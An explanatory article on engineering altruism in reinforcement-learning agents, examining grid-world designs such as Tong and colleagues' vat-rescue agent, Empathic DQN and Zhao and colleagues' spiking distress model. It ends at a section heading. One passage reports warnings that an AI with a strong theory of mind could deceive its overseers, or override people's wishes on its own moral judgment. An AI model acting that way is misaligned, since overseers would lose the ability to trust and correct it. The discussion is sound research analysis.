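# Engineering altruism in AI agents through self-experience and models of empathy: what has been demonstrated and what would count as evidence

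## What altruism, empathy and self-experience mean for an artificial agent

Research on altruism in artificial agents draws on machine learning, moral psychology and AI safety. In most methods for making an agent behave well, people write rules or rate the agent's behaviour, then train it to comply. A smaller group of researchers wants the agent to have its own reason to help. Their agents learn from experience which situations are good or bad for themselves, then use what they learned to judge someone else's situation. The researchers describe the result with terms from human psychology, such as empathy and altruism, but it is not obvious that these terms fit.

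*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) models a small grid world on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, the boy who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. An agent moves from square to square towards a goal, and the environment rewards it only for getting there quickly. In one layout, a human figure is trapped in a vat off to the side. The agent leaves its route, smashes the vat, and then continues to the goal. What would have to be true of this agent for the rescue to be altruism?

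The rescue alone doesn't show that an agent is altruistic. In another layout, where the occupied vat stands on the shortest path, an ordinary agent with nothing in its design that concerns the figure freed the figure in 98.7% of episodes, because smashing the vat shortened the trip.

### Three senses of altruism

Part of the difficulty is that "altruism" has several meanings. *Altruism across disciplines* (Clavien and Chapuisat, 2012) distinguishes the ones used in research on humans and other animals, and three of them matter here.

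Costly helping behaviour, also called behavioural altruism, is an act that benefits someone else at some cost to the agent, when the agent can foresee no way of recovering that cost. Helping behaviour is broader and includes any action that benefits another, whatever caused it. An observer who knows the costs and benefits can identify both without knowing the agent's motives.

An act is biologically altruistic if it reduces the actor's expected number of offspring and increases another's. The standard examples, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, are vampire bats that regurgitate blood for hungry members of their group and sterile worker insects that spend their lives caring for the queen's brood. The definition does not require intention, and the insects presumably have none. A parent who cares for a child for the child's own sake usually is not altruistic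 in this sense, because the care increases the parent's own reproductive success. A grid-world agent has no offspring, so the definition does not apply to it. Engineering work draws on biology in a different way. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces human morality to mammals' care for their young and proposes building the underlying capacities into machines. This may be a good source of designs, but how caring evolved in mammals does not show what motivates an agent with a different history.

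Psychological altruism is helping that comes from wanting another's good for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains "for its own sake" by distinguishing instrumental from ultimate desires. Someone who wants to go to Main Street only because the best coffee is there has an instrumental desire to go, and would lose that desire if the coffee were gone. An ultimate desire does not depend on another desire in this way. Clavien and Chapuisat set a strict standard, under which no self-directed consideration, whether pleasure, honour or the avoidance of pain, may be causally responsible for the act. People have long disputed whether even humans ever meet this standard.

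To be altruistic, the agent in the grid world would have to meet at least three conditions. It would need states that work like desires. One of those states would have to concern the condition of the figure in the vat. The agent would also have to hold that state for its own sake, rather than because freeing the figure leads to something else the agent pursues. If the last condition fails, the rescue is instrumental helping.

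The engineers measure costly helping behaviour, which is more modest than altruism in the psychological sense. Tong and colleagues report the share of episodes in which the agent frees the figure and the share of vats that it leaves intact. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, count how many helping acts an agent performs in every ten episodes and measure what it gives up to perform them. Their definition of altruism, the sacrifice of self-interest for the greater well-being of others, also fits this behavioural sense. But the words "altruism" and "moral agent" in the papers' titles suggest the psychological sense to an ordinary reader, and both papers encourage that reading by referring to intrinsic altruistic motivation.

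Researchers outside AI also shift from defining altruism by behaviour to making claims about motives. Clavien and Chapuisat found that two experimental economists adopted an explicitly behavioural definition and then, on the same page, credited their subjects with altruistic motives. Tong and colleagues do acknowledge that their mechanism does not depend on the agent understanding human morality.

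### Three components of empathy

Empathy is supposed to supply the missing motive, but the term also has several meanings. Cognitive empathy, or theory of mind, means working out what another agent perceives, believes, wants or feels. Affective empathy, which Zhao and colleagues call emotional empathy, means entering a state like another agent's because that agent is in it. Empathic concern means being motivated to improve the other agent's situation.

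Cognitive empathy, affective empathy and concern can occur separately. A swindler has cognitive empathy without concern. He has to know what his victim hopes for, fears and will believe, and the better he understands the victim, the more he can take. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in Carnegie Council's *Against Empathy* (2016) that understanding other minds is a form of intelligence, as useful to con men and torturers as to people who want to do good. Affective empathy can also occur without concern, as when a bystander is so upset by an accident that he hurries away from it. The primatologist Frans de Waal's classification, which *Empathy During Crises* summarises, also allows for sympathetic concern in a person who does not share the sufferer's emotion.

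The swindler is a safer example than the psychopath, who is the usual clinical illustration because psychopaths are thought to understand feelings normally but not share them. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (Burghart, Sahm and colleagues, 2024) notes that two meta-analyses found deficits in both understanding and sharing feelings, with the deficit in sharing only slightly larger.

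In daily life the components of empathy usually occur together, which is probably why one word covers them all. Participants in *The Experience of Empathy in Everyday Life* reported sharing an emotion, taking the other's perspective and feeling compassion all at once in 75% of the cases where they empathised, and only one of the three in 5%. In a machine, a designer can install one component and leave out the rest. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) gave agents a model for predicting a partner and, separately, a coupling weight λ that sets how much the partner's outcomes count. With λ at zero, prediction alone did not bring about cooperation.

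The labels researchers give their mechanisms therefore need some care. Tong and colleagues call theirs theory of mind, and Zhao and colleagues call theirs emotional empathy. But in both designs the agent helps because of a further step, which serves the function of empathic concern. The designers feed the estimate of the other's condition, or the shared distress, into the quantity that the agent learns to increase.

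### How a reward-driven agent comes to choose

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. At each moment the agent is in a state (in a grid world, the position of everything on the board). It takes an action, the state changes, and it receives a number, the reward. A run from start to finish is an episode. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode.

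Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so that with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 now. The value of an action in a state, or Q-value, is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes that action and chooses as well as possible afterwards. When the outcome of each action is certain, this gives a simple rule:

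Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward for action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Once an agent has its Q-values, it can take the action with the highest value at every step without further planning. In larger problems, a neural network estimates the values, commonly a deep Q-network (DQN).

Suppose four squares lie in a row. The first has a switch that frees a trapped figure, the agent stands on the second, the third is empty, and the fourth is the agent's own goal. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The penalty and reward match those in the grid world of Zhao and colleagues, while the layout and the discount factor of 0.9 are only for illustration.

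If the agent goes right, it reaches the goal in two steps. Its reward is −1 for the first step and a net 9 for the second, so the value of going right is −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.10. If it goes left, it reaches the switch in one step and the goal three steps later, so the value of going left is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 9 = 3.85. The agent goes right because that value is higher, and the figure stays where it is.

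Now the designer adds an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes internally instead of receiving from the task. The agent gets this reward once, when it reaches the switch and the other's distress ends.

| First move | Task reward only | Intrinsic reward of 2 | Intrinsic reward of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, straight to the goal | 7.10 | 7.10 | 7.10 |
| Left, to the switch first | 3.85 | 5.85 | 8.85 |

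The agent switches to helping once the intrinsic reward exceeds 3.25, the difference between the two values in the first column. Below that, the agent may detect the other's distress and still not help.

The example also shows that whether an agent helps at a loss to itself, which looked like the easy sense of altruism, depends on which rewards are counted. The agent gives up 3.25 in task reward to help and never gets it back, but training also counts an intrinsic reward of 5 for helping. Clavien and Chapuisat's definition excludes acts with a foreseeable compensation, so the agent meets it only if the intrinsic reward does not count as compensation. That reading is defensible, because an intrinsic reward is a number in a training procedure and nobody has shown that it resembles a pleasure, but it also makes the intrinsic reward poor evidence of a caring motive.

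Training an agent by reward does not by itself rule out an altruistic motive, but the agent would still need to have an ultimate desire for another's welfare. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz argue that such a desire counts as altruistic even if the agent acquired it through reward, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on empirical approaches to altruism. They call this non-classical altruism because the desire's origin leaves it with a trace of egoism.

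Researchers use ablation to find out which part of a design produces a behaviour. They remove or disable one component and see what disappears with it. When Tong and colleagues removed the empathy term from the reward, the rescue rate fell from 99.8% to zero in the layout where the rescue requires a detour. The term therefore causes the detour, as expected, since no other part of the reward function rewarded a rescue. This kind of ablation identifies a cause but can't establish whether that cause amounts to concern.

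### Self-experience and the case for a motive from within

This programme differs from simply rewarding an agent for being kind because the agent judges another's condition using self-experience, the data it has gathered from what happens to itself. *Brain-inspired and Self-based Artificial Intelligence* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) places self-experience within five ascending levels of self. An agent begins with perception and learning and then forms a model of its own body. At the third level, the autonomous self, it explores, gathers experience and learns what its actions cause. The social self uses that experience to understand the thoughts and emotions of others, and Zeng, Zhao and colleagues expect moral decisions to arise at this level. The highest level is a conceptual self, with an identity and values.

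Self-experience is much simpler in the working systems. In the vat world, the agent can move into a vat by mistake and stay stuck until the episode ends, and its record of such moves helps it estimate how bad a vat is. In Zhao and colleagues' grid world, when an agent meets danger, its simulated distress neurons fire and its colour turns from green to red. This links red with distress, so the agent can respond when another agent turns red. Neither system requires the agent to feel anything.

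Zhao and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the ethical situations an agent will meet, or all the rules it would need, so rewards written for particular cases, such as "free trapped people", tend to work only in those cases. In the co-alignment paper, Zeng and colleagues add that a system which follows a constraint without understanding its purpose will fail in ways its supervisors did not anticipate. They also expect supervision to stop working once an AI system is much more capable than the people who rate its behaviour, because their ratings will no longer be good enough to correct it. An agent that knows from its own history what harm is, and treats harm to others as it treats harm to itself, should in principle recognise harm in a case that no rule mentions. Zeng and colleagues compare this to the golden rule and want it in place early, while people can still control the systems.

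One weakness of the argument is its assumption that what is bad for the agent is bad for the other. Tong and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that both live in the same environment and can expect similar outcomes from it. The assumption is reasonable when the other is stuck in a vat, since being stuck is much the same for anyone. It is less reasonable when a person is humiliated or short of sleep, because a grid-world agent has no experience of either.

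The other difficulty is that experiencing harm does not by itself make an agent care about harm to others. The designers add that part. Zhao and colleagues even state it as a duty, "Never remaining indifferent to others in distress", and give the empathic reward extra weight to enforce it. This is surely a rule imposed from outside, so "intrinsic" can only mean that the agent computes the reward internally. The remaining difference from external rules is that one general term replaces a list of cases. That would be a real gain if the term worked in unforeseen cases, but the evidence so far is thin. Tong and colleagues obtained rescue rates above 99% in all four of their layouts with a trapped figure. However, they trained agents in each layout, so the result shows that the same reward design works in several versions of a small world, but not how a trained agent would act in a situation it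 had never met.

The researchers do not propose abandoning rules. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that empathy can favour relatives and one's own group, and they limit their claims to the part of morality concerned with care and harm. Zeng and colleagues warn that an AI system with a good theory of mind could use it to deceive its overseers, and that an agent acting on its own standard of justice may decide a moral dilemma in a way people would not want. For such cases they keep external supervision, with fixed limits that the agent's own motives may not override.

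## Judging another's situation by values learned from one's own experience

An agent can judge another's situation by estimating how well it would do in the other's place. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) presents Empathic DQN, an algorithm based on this idea and loosely inspired by the golden rule. Empathic DQN is the forerunner of Tong and colleagues' vat-smashing agent, and its main weakness explains why their design is less direct.

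Empathic DQN trains two networks. One learns ordinary Q-values from the agent's own rewards. To train the other, the program takes the state that follows an action, constructs an imaginary version in which the agent and its neighbour have swapped places, and looks up the best Q-value the agent would have there. Both estimates go into a weighted average:

Q_emp(s, a) = (1 − w) · Q(s, a) + w · γ · max Q(s′_swap, a′)

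The coupling weight w sets how much the neighbour's position counts. Bussmann and colleagues express it as a degree of selfishness equal to 1 − w. The agent is an ordinary DQN when w is zero, and at higher values it gives up some of its own reward if that leaves the neighbour in a position the agent rates highly.

In one experiment, a robot shared a small grid with a cat that wandered at random. The robot earned 1 for every step it stayed in working order, up to 500 steps. When the two collided, the one above or to the right harmed the other. More selfish robots harmed the cat more often and survived more easily, because the cat was the only danger on the grid. Robots with a higher coupling weight learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming it. They had learned from their own collisions that a collision is bad, and the swap applied this to the cat. A standard DQN with a hand-written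 penalty of 100 for harming the cat also harmed it less, so the behaviour alone would not be enough to identify that reasoning.

The swap works here because a collision is bad for both the robot and the cat. In the other experiment, a robot and a human collected batteries, and Bussmann and colleagues gave both the same schedule of diminishing returns, so the robot's values again matched the human's. The swap gives wrong answers when goals differ. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may earn reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, but a cat gets nothing from a socket. Such a robot would judge a cat beside the socket to be better off than a cat asleep across the room. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the golden rule may have to be replaced by a "platinum rule" of treating others as they would want.

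### When the other has different goals

One way around the problem is to start from the other's values. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) gives the agent a list of value functions that others in the environment might have, with a probability for each. In the basic version, the agent works alone and receives an extra reward when it finishes. This reward is the average value, over that list, of the state it leaves behind, multiplied by a coupling weight that the paper calls a caring coefficient.

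The idea was tested in a grid world where agents build boxes in a factory with only one key. In the version where two agents work at the same time, the caring agent's behaviour changes at two values of the weight.

| Weight on the other's reward | What the caring agent does | Its own total | The other's total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
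| Above 1 | Waits and lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key leaves the agent 1 worse off and the other 90 better off, so it is worth doing once the weight exceeds 1/90. Waiting leaves the agent 8 worse off and the other 8 better off, so the weight has to exceed 1, and the sum does not improve. In the version where one agent follows the other, a large weight even led the first agent to carry wood to the factory for the next one, who could have fetched it just as easily or more easily. The designer picks the weight, which determines how considerate the agent is, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could equally set it so that the agent works to make others worse off.

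One variant penalizes harm without rewarding help, because the extra reward cannot rise above the value the others had at the start. When several agents took turns with a doll, an agent without this cap left the doll closer to most of the others, while a capped agent left it where it was because moving it would have disadvantaged one of them. A capped agent would have no reason to free a person who was already in a vat when the episode began.

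This method relies on a list of value functions for the people around the agent, but Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed how an agent would acquire realistic ones. In *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022) use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from someone's behaviour the rewards that would make it sensible. Their agent then trains on a weighted sum of its own rewards and the inferred ones.

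The coupling weight in their design changes with the situation. For each action, the program compares how good the resulting state is for the other agent and for the learner, and scales the difference ρ to lie between −1 and 1. The weight on the other's reward is

w = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−cρ))

where c is a constant that the user sets. With c at 5, for illustration, an action that favours the other by half the maximum difference gives a weight of 0.08, and one that favours the learner by as much gives 0.92. The rule keeps the agent from offering itself to a predator because the predator would enjoy the meal. In their tests the agent avoided harming an adversary and assisted another agent that needed help, with little loss on its own task.

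Inverse reinforcement learning has a well-known ambiguity, since someone who walks from A to B may be drawn to B or may be getting away from A. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2024) reduces this ambiguity by using the learner's own values. In the paper's example, a person who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice sees someone enjoying liquorice, and makes sense of it by imagining that the liquorice is chocolate. In EMOTE, a network alters the other agent's state as little as possible until the learner, acting on its own values, would do in that state what the other agent actually did. The learner's Q-values for the altered state are then used to estimate the other agent's Q-values. This handles differing goals, but it assumes that for everything one agent values, the other values something to a similar degree, so an agent built this way could not discover that the other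 has much more at stake than it does.

A person stuck in a vat is a hard case for any method that learns from behaviour, because he does nothing. Unless the agent had watched him before he fell in, it would either have no behaviour to learn from or treat his stillness as evidence that he prefers to stay.

### Random rewards in place of goals

In Tong and colleagues' work, the agent values a situation by how well it would serve many arbitrary goals, without using the other's actual goals. Tong and colleagues take this idea from attainable utility preservation, a method that discourages an agent from changing its own ability to earn a set of other rewards. The method's inventors first chose those rewards at random.

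Before training, the program generates 30 random reward functions, R₁ to R₃₀. Each assigns numbers between 0 and 1 to the states and actions of the grid world, without regard to the agent's real goal. The agent never pursues these rewards. It moves about the real grid, and after every step the program uses what happened to update a separate value estimate for each random function:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← max[ Qᵢ(s, a), Rᵢ(s, a) + γ · max Qᵢ(s′, a′) ]

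The second entry in the brackets is the ordinary rule for Q-values. Because of the outer maximum, an estimate can rise but never fall. This is harmless in a grid where every action has one certain outcome, because low starting estimates rise to their true values and stop. In an uncertain world, the program would keep the value of the luckiest outcome the agent had experienced, as if the agent could get that outcome whenever it chose. A vat from which one occupant in a hundred escapes would end up valued almost as highly as open ground.

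From these estimates the program computes a penalty for side effects:

R_nse(s, a) = average over i of | min(0, Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no action)) |

This is the amount by which an action reduces what the agent itself could attain, compared with standing still for that step. Gains do not offset losses. Comparing each state with the start of the episode instead would penalise the agent for changes it had not caused, and comparing it with a world in which the agent had never acted would penalise it again at every later step for breaking a single vat.

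The empathy term applies the same estimates to the other's position:

R_emp(s, a) = average over i of ( Qᵢ(s_others, a) − Qᵢ(s_others, no action) )

Here s_others is the state as seen from the other's position, and both gains and losses count. The action a is the rescuer's, taken from outside the vat. But the agent learned Qᵢ from its own actions, none of which ever got it out of a vat, so the value of being rescued cannot come from a memory of rescue. The formula makes sense if it compares standing on an open square with standing in a vat, since the agent knows both situations.

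The agent then trains as an ordinary DQN on a combined reward:

R_total = (R_env − α · R_nse + β · R_emp) / ((α + β) / 2)

R_env is the task reward: 1.00 for reaching the goal and −0.01 for each step. The weight α sets how much damage counts, and the coupling weight β sets how much the other's situation counts. Dividing by the average of α and β scales every reward equally, so it does not change which behaviour is best.

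### Why the agent has to get stuck

Tong and colleagues built vats that the agent could walk into but not leave, so that it could share the trapped person's experience. The agent acts at random for the first 500 of its 10,000 training episodes, which gives it many chances to walk into a vat.

When an agent is inside a vat, every action leaves it there. Each Qᵢ for that position therefore converges to the value of staying in that spot, while on open ground it converges to the value of the best spot within reach. An agent that had never entered a vat would not have learned values for being in one, and would have no basis for rating a vat below an open square.

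A simplified example shows how this produces a reward for rescue. The discount factor is 0.9, each random function attaches its reward to a square, and the person has one free square next to the vat. Under one random function, the person's square gives a reward of 0.2 and the free square gives 0.8. A trapped person collects 0.2 at every step, for a total discounted reward of 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.0. A free person collects 0.2 once, moves, and then collects 0.8 at every step, for a total of 0.2 + 0.9 × 8.0 = 7.4. Under another function, the person's square gives 0.7 and nothing nearby gives more, so a free person would stay put.

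| Random reward function | Value if trapped | Value if free | Gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free square pays more | 2.0 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Person's own square pays most | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 2.7 |

The agent earns 2.7 times β for smashing the vat. With the discount factor Tong and colleagues used, 0.99, the same two functions would give an average gain of 29.7, compared with 1.00 for reaching the goal. The actual gain depends on the grid and on which random functions the program draws, but rescue could easily outweigh everything else in the agent's reward.

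The empathy term measures the options open to the person. In the example, the gain from release is nine times the difference between the highest reward within reach and the reward on the person's own square. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the person's square has an average reward of 0.5, the better of two squares 0.67, and the best of five 0.83. Counting only the person's own square and those one step away, the average gain is 1.5 for releasing someone into a corridor with one open square and 3.0 for releasing them into open ground with four.

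The calculation does not include how the person feels. The agent would calculate the same number for a frightened child, a calm one, and someone who had climbed into the vat to hide and would be worse off if it were smashed. Release never counts as a loss because, under random rewards, a free person can always stay put. An injury that hurt badly but left the victim able to move around would not change the number. The vat agent also does not infer human intentions, which Zeng and colleagues, whose wider programme includes this work, expect empathy to let AI systems do.

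Counting options still has some merit when nobody has told the agent what the other wants, since most goals are easier to reach from outside a vat. Other researchers have used similar measures. Senadeera and colleagues describe an agent by Franzmeyer and colleagues that learned to maximise another agent's future choices, for example by opening a door. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report that Du and colleagues had an AI assistant increase a person's ability to control what happens next, and that in some cases this worked better than guessing the person's goal and helping with it.

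### The six layouts

Tong and colleagues posted their paper on 31 December 2024. In the revised version of 7 January 2025, they tested the design in six layouts of a seven-by-five grid, two with only empty vats and four with a trapped person. The agent can move in four directions, stand still, or smash every vat next to it at once. They repeated the training with six random seeds, so that chance events differed between runs, and averaged the results. They measured rescue rates and the number of surviving vats over the last 100 training episodes, when the agent still took one action in a hundred at random.

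The ablation compared agents trained on the task reward alone (a plain DQN) with agents trained on that reward plus the damage penalty, the empathy term, or both.

| Layout | Measure | Task reward only | Plus damage penalty | Plus empathy term | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vat on the direct path, nobody trapped | Vats left intact | 3.8% | 99.5% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| Vat on the direct path, person trapped | Rescues | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
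| | Vats left intact | 1.3% | 99.7% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Person off to the side | Rescues | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| | Vats left intact | 100% | 100% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| C-shape, nobody trapped | Vats left intact | 49.9% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 66.6% |
| C-shape, person trapped | Rescues | 0.3% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| | Vats left intact | 50.2% | 73.3% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Smash and detour | Rescues | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |
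| | Vats left intact | 97.3% | 100% | 56.1% | 51.9% |

The clearest result comes from comparing the two direct-path layouts. An agent with both the damage penalty and the empathy term walks around the vat when it is empty and smashes it when someone is inside. With only the damage penalty, the agent leaves the person in the vat, and with only the empathy term, it breaks empty vats to take a shortcut.

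The damage penalty was less effective in the other layouts. In the C-shaped layout with nobody trapped, the full agent still broke a third of the vats, although Tong and colleagues count damage avoidance as achieved in all six layouts. Where someone was trapped, the penalty made no useful difference once the empathy term was present. The most direct test is the smash-and-detour layout, where a blow from the nearest spot would free the person but also break an empty vat, and the agent walks further to strike from above. Tong and colleagues attribute the extra walk to care for the environment, but agents without the damage penalty left slightly more vats standing. They suggest that sparing vats may also serve the other's interests, which is possible because the random rewards give some value to almost any state, including states with intact vats.

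They also found that the design still worked when they replaced the network's neurons with spiking ones, which communicate in brief pulses, as the distress neurons of Zhao and colleagues do.

Empathic DQN did worse in their comparison. It reached the goal but smashed vats freely, and it freed the person reliably only when the occupied vat was close to the shortest path. Tong and colleagues conclude that its empathy is not strong enough. The algorithm that Bussmann and colleagues published suggests a more specific cause, because its estimate for the neighbour covers only the state immediately after the agent's action. Two or more steps from the vat, every available move leaves the person trapped in the next state. The neighbour's part of the average is then practically the same for every move, so the agent's own goal determines where it goes, and empathy gives it a reason to smash the vat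 only once it is beside it. Tong and colleagues avoid this by making the empathy term a reward, because Q-learning passes the value of a later reward back to the steps before it. Their method's advantage in the detour layouts may therefore come more from where the term enters the learning rule than from the random rewards. Testing a version of Empathic DQN that feeds its swapped values into the reward would help settle this.

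### The rescue that was a shortcut

In the layout where the occupied vat stands on the direct path, the plain DQN has a rescue rate of 98.7% because smashing the vat is slightly quicker than going around it. Smashing it takes one step and going around takes at least two, so with a penalty of 0.01 per step, the agent saves about 0.01 points by freeing the person.

In this layout, the plain DQN behaves almost the same as the full agent, which frees the person in 99.8% of episodes. But the plain DQN smashes the vat about as often when it is empty, so the person's presence makes almost no difference. When the person is off to the side, the plain DQN never frees him, and in the other two layouts where rescue is not on its way, it frees him in 0.3% and 3.5% of episodes. When the designers penalize breaking things, its rescue rate on the direct path drops from 98.7% to 0.3%, as it goes around the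 vat and leaves the person inside.

A rescue is therefore weak evidence about what caused it unless it reduces the agent's other rewards. The layouts with a detour meet this condition, so Tong and colleagues' argument depends mostly on them.

### What the designers supplied in advance

Tong and colleagues' agent needs no access to the other's rewards, which they present as an advantage over Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' method. But it still needs to see the whole grid and to have a separate input layer that marks where the other is. It therefore does not have to find the person, or work out that he is a person and the vat is not. By building that layer and feeding it into the empathy term, the designers also decided whose situation matters.

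The assumption that the other gets stuck in the same way as the agent holds in the grid because the grid was designed that way. In the story of Sima Guang, the child was in danger of drowning, and an agent whose only experience of vats is being unable to leave them has learned nothing about drowning. If the agent could climb out of a vat unaided, it would rate a drowning child as able to leave.

The agent's contribution is simple to calculate because the victim never moves. Any change in his situation must come from the agent, so its contribution is exactly the difference between acting and doing nothing. If he could climb out by himself, or might run into another vat once free, the program would have to predict what he would do in each case. Random rewards give no basis for that prediction because they do not represent what he wants.

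Tong and colleagues varied the weights α and β between 1 and 20 and found that the results hardly changed in most layouts, although at 1 the agent sometimes broke empty vats to save time. They take this as a sign of robustness. But they kept α and β equal in all but two settings, and with equal weights the formula for the combined reward reduces to R_env / α − R_nse + R_emp. Raising both weights together therefore only reduces the relative weight of the agent's own goal. It doesn't change the balance between sparing property and freeing people, which is the moral conflict the layouts are supposed to pose.

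The experiments also do not test the role of self-experience. Tong and colleagues removed terms from the reward but not the agent's history of getting stuck. The natural control would be an agent with the same reward formula that had never entered a vat or could walk in and out freely. If the theory is right, that agent should leave the person where he is. If it frees him anyway, something other than its own bad experience must explain the rescue.

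Agents may eventually learn some of what the designers supplied. In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) try to detect other agents by observation, without a marker that gives their location. The observer again starts from its own case. A thing in the environment is probably an agent if the observer can predict its movements by assuming that it chooses actions much as the observer does.

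A network first learns to collect food in a 15-by-15 grid. A copy of it then watches another agent heading for the lower-left edge, alongside a decoy that moves at random. The observer sees only the succession of states, with no labels for who acted or what they did. It adjusts its perception, its model of how actions change the world and its values until they predict what happens next, with a penalty for straying far from where they started. The observer is then tested on the edge game itself. Averaged over five runs, it did far better than a random walk after 35 episodes and came close to the agent it had watched, which would have been unlikely if it had modelled the decoy instead.

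This is an early result with one real agent, one decoy and a full view of the grid, and the observer's network had the same structure as the watched agent's. Kuhn and colleagues cover only detection and prediction. They hope later to combine the observer's policy with the policies it infers, so that it acts for others as well as itself, but the present system has no coupling weight and does not help other agents. It would probably also fail to recognise the person in the vat as an agent, because it recognises agents by how they move.

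## Sharing another agent's distress signal

Zhao and colleagues' model, posted in October 2024 and revised in November 2025, starts from outward signs of distress, which an agent can show even when it cannot move. Their agent learns what its own distress looks like from the outside, and when it sees the same sign on another agent, its own distress neurons fire. This lowers its reward, so it learns to do whatever makes the firing stop. Tong and colleagues' agent instead works out what it could achieve from the other's position.

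The research group had worked on this idea before in *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022), where it argued that affective empathy forms gradually as an individual develops, beginning with the experience of its own emotions. Most computer models of empathy at the time recognised and imitated human facial expressions or emotional speech, without developing empathy from emotional experience of their own.

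### Learning what distress looks like

The model is a spiking neural network. Each neuron adds up the pulses it receives, gradually loses the total if no more arrive, and sends its own pulse when the total passes a threshold. The timing of the pulses therefore carries information that a learning rule can use.

The rule here is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which strengthens the connection from one neuron to another when the first fires shortly before the second. Zhao and colleagues use

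Δw = 0.5 · e^(−Δt / 20)

where Δw is the increase in the connection's strength and Δt is the gap between the two pulses in milliseconds. A gap of 5 milliseconds adds 0.39, a gap of 20 adds 0.18, and a gap of 100 adds only 0.003.

The part of the network that handles empathy has three groups of neurons. Emotion neurons represent the agent's distress, perception neurons respond to outward signs, and mirror neurons connect the two. (Mirror neurons in the brain respond both when an animal does something and when it watches another do it.) In the self-experience phase, the agent wanders around a grid and runs into danger. Its emotion neurons fire first, followed by the mirror neurons after 100 milliseconds and the perception neurons after 200, as the agent's colour changes from green to red. Single pulses that far apart would hardly strengthen a connection, so most of the learning presumably happens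 while the groups are firing together.

When the agent later sees another agent turn red, activity has to run the opposite way, from the perception neurons through the mirror neurons to the emotion neurons. Zhao and colleagues explain that these groups are connected in both directions, and that activity passing back and forth strengthens the connections each way. Eventually the colour red alone makes the emotion neurons fire, whichever agent has turned red.

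The agent therefore needs no access to the other's internal state. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), by contrast, agents read their partners' states directly, though the paper suggests that inferring them from emotional behaviour would be more realistic. Such inference works only if both agents show distress in the same way. If the other agent turned red when it was content, the learner would mistake this for distress.

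### From shared distress to a reward

The emotion neurons inhibit a group of "dopamine" neurons, which fire less when the agent is distressed. Neuroscientists associate dopamine in the brain with the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, and the model copies this. At each step, the program compares the dopamine neurons' firing rate S with a running prediction P, and then moves the prediction a fifth of the way towards the actual rate:

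δ(t) = S(t) − P(t)

P(t+1) = P(t) + 0.2 · δ(t)

The empathic reward is 30 times the difference, and the agent learns from the sum of this and its task reward:

R_moral = R_self-task + 30 · δ(t)

Suppose, for illustration, that the dopamine neurons normally fire at a rate of 0.4, the prediction has settled at 0.4, and shared distress lowers the rate to 0. When the other agent turns red, the agent loses 12 points on the first step. The prediction then starts to fall, so the agent loses 9.6 points on the next step and only 1.3 points ten steps after the first. If the agent helps after the prediction has reached zero, it gains 12 points, then 9.6, and so on. The reward depends on changes in distress, so an agent that does nothing soon stops losing points even if the other agent is still suffering.

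One merit of this arrangement is that causing distress and then relieving it earns the agent nothing overall. If the agent earned points for relief but lost none when the distress began, it would have a reason to cause harm in order to undo it. Under Zhao and colleagues' equations, the penalties and rewards over any period add up to 150 times the net change in the prediction, so they cancel out once the prediction is back where it started. It is unclear whether their agent would learn that it has nothing to gain, because it has no way to cause distress in the rescue task and its learning rule does not add up rewards over the long run.

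A separate part of the network chooses actions. Its inputs are the agent's own position and one number for the shared emotion, which is −1 during distress and 0 otherwise. Fifty neurons represent each action, and the agent takes the action whose group fires most. Each connection keeps a short-lived trace of recent activity, and when a reward arrives, its strength changes by the reward multiplied by the trace. Unlike a DQN, the spiking network does not estimate future rewards.

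These inputs do not include where the other agent is, why it is distressed or what would help. The agent learns by trial and error that the distress stops when it reaches a particular square. It helps because helping restores its own dopamine signal, a motive that many people would call egoistic.

### The rescue task

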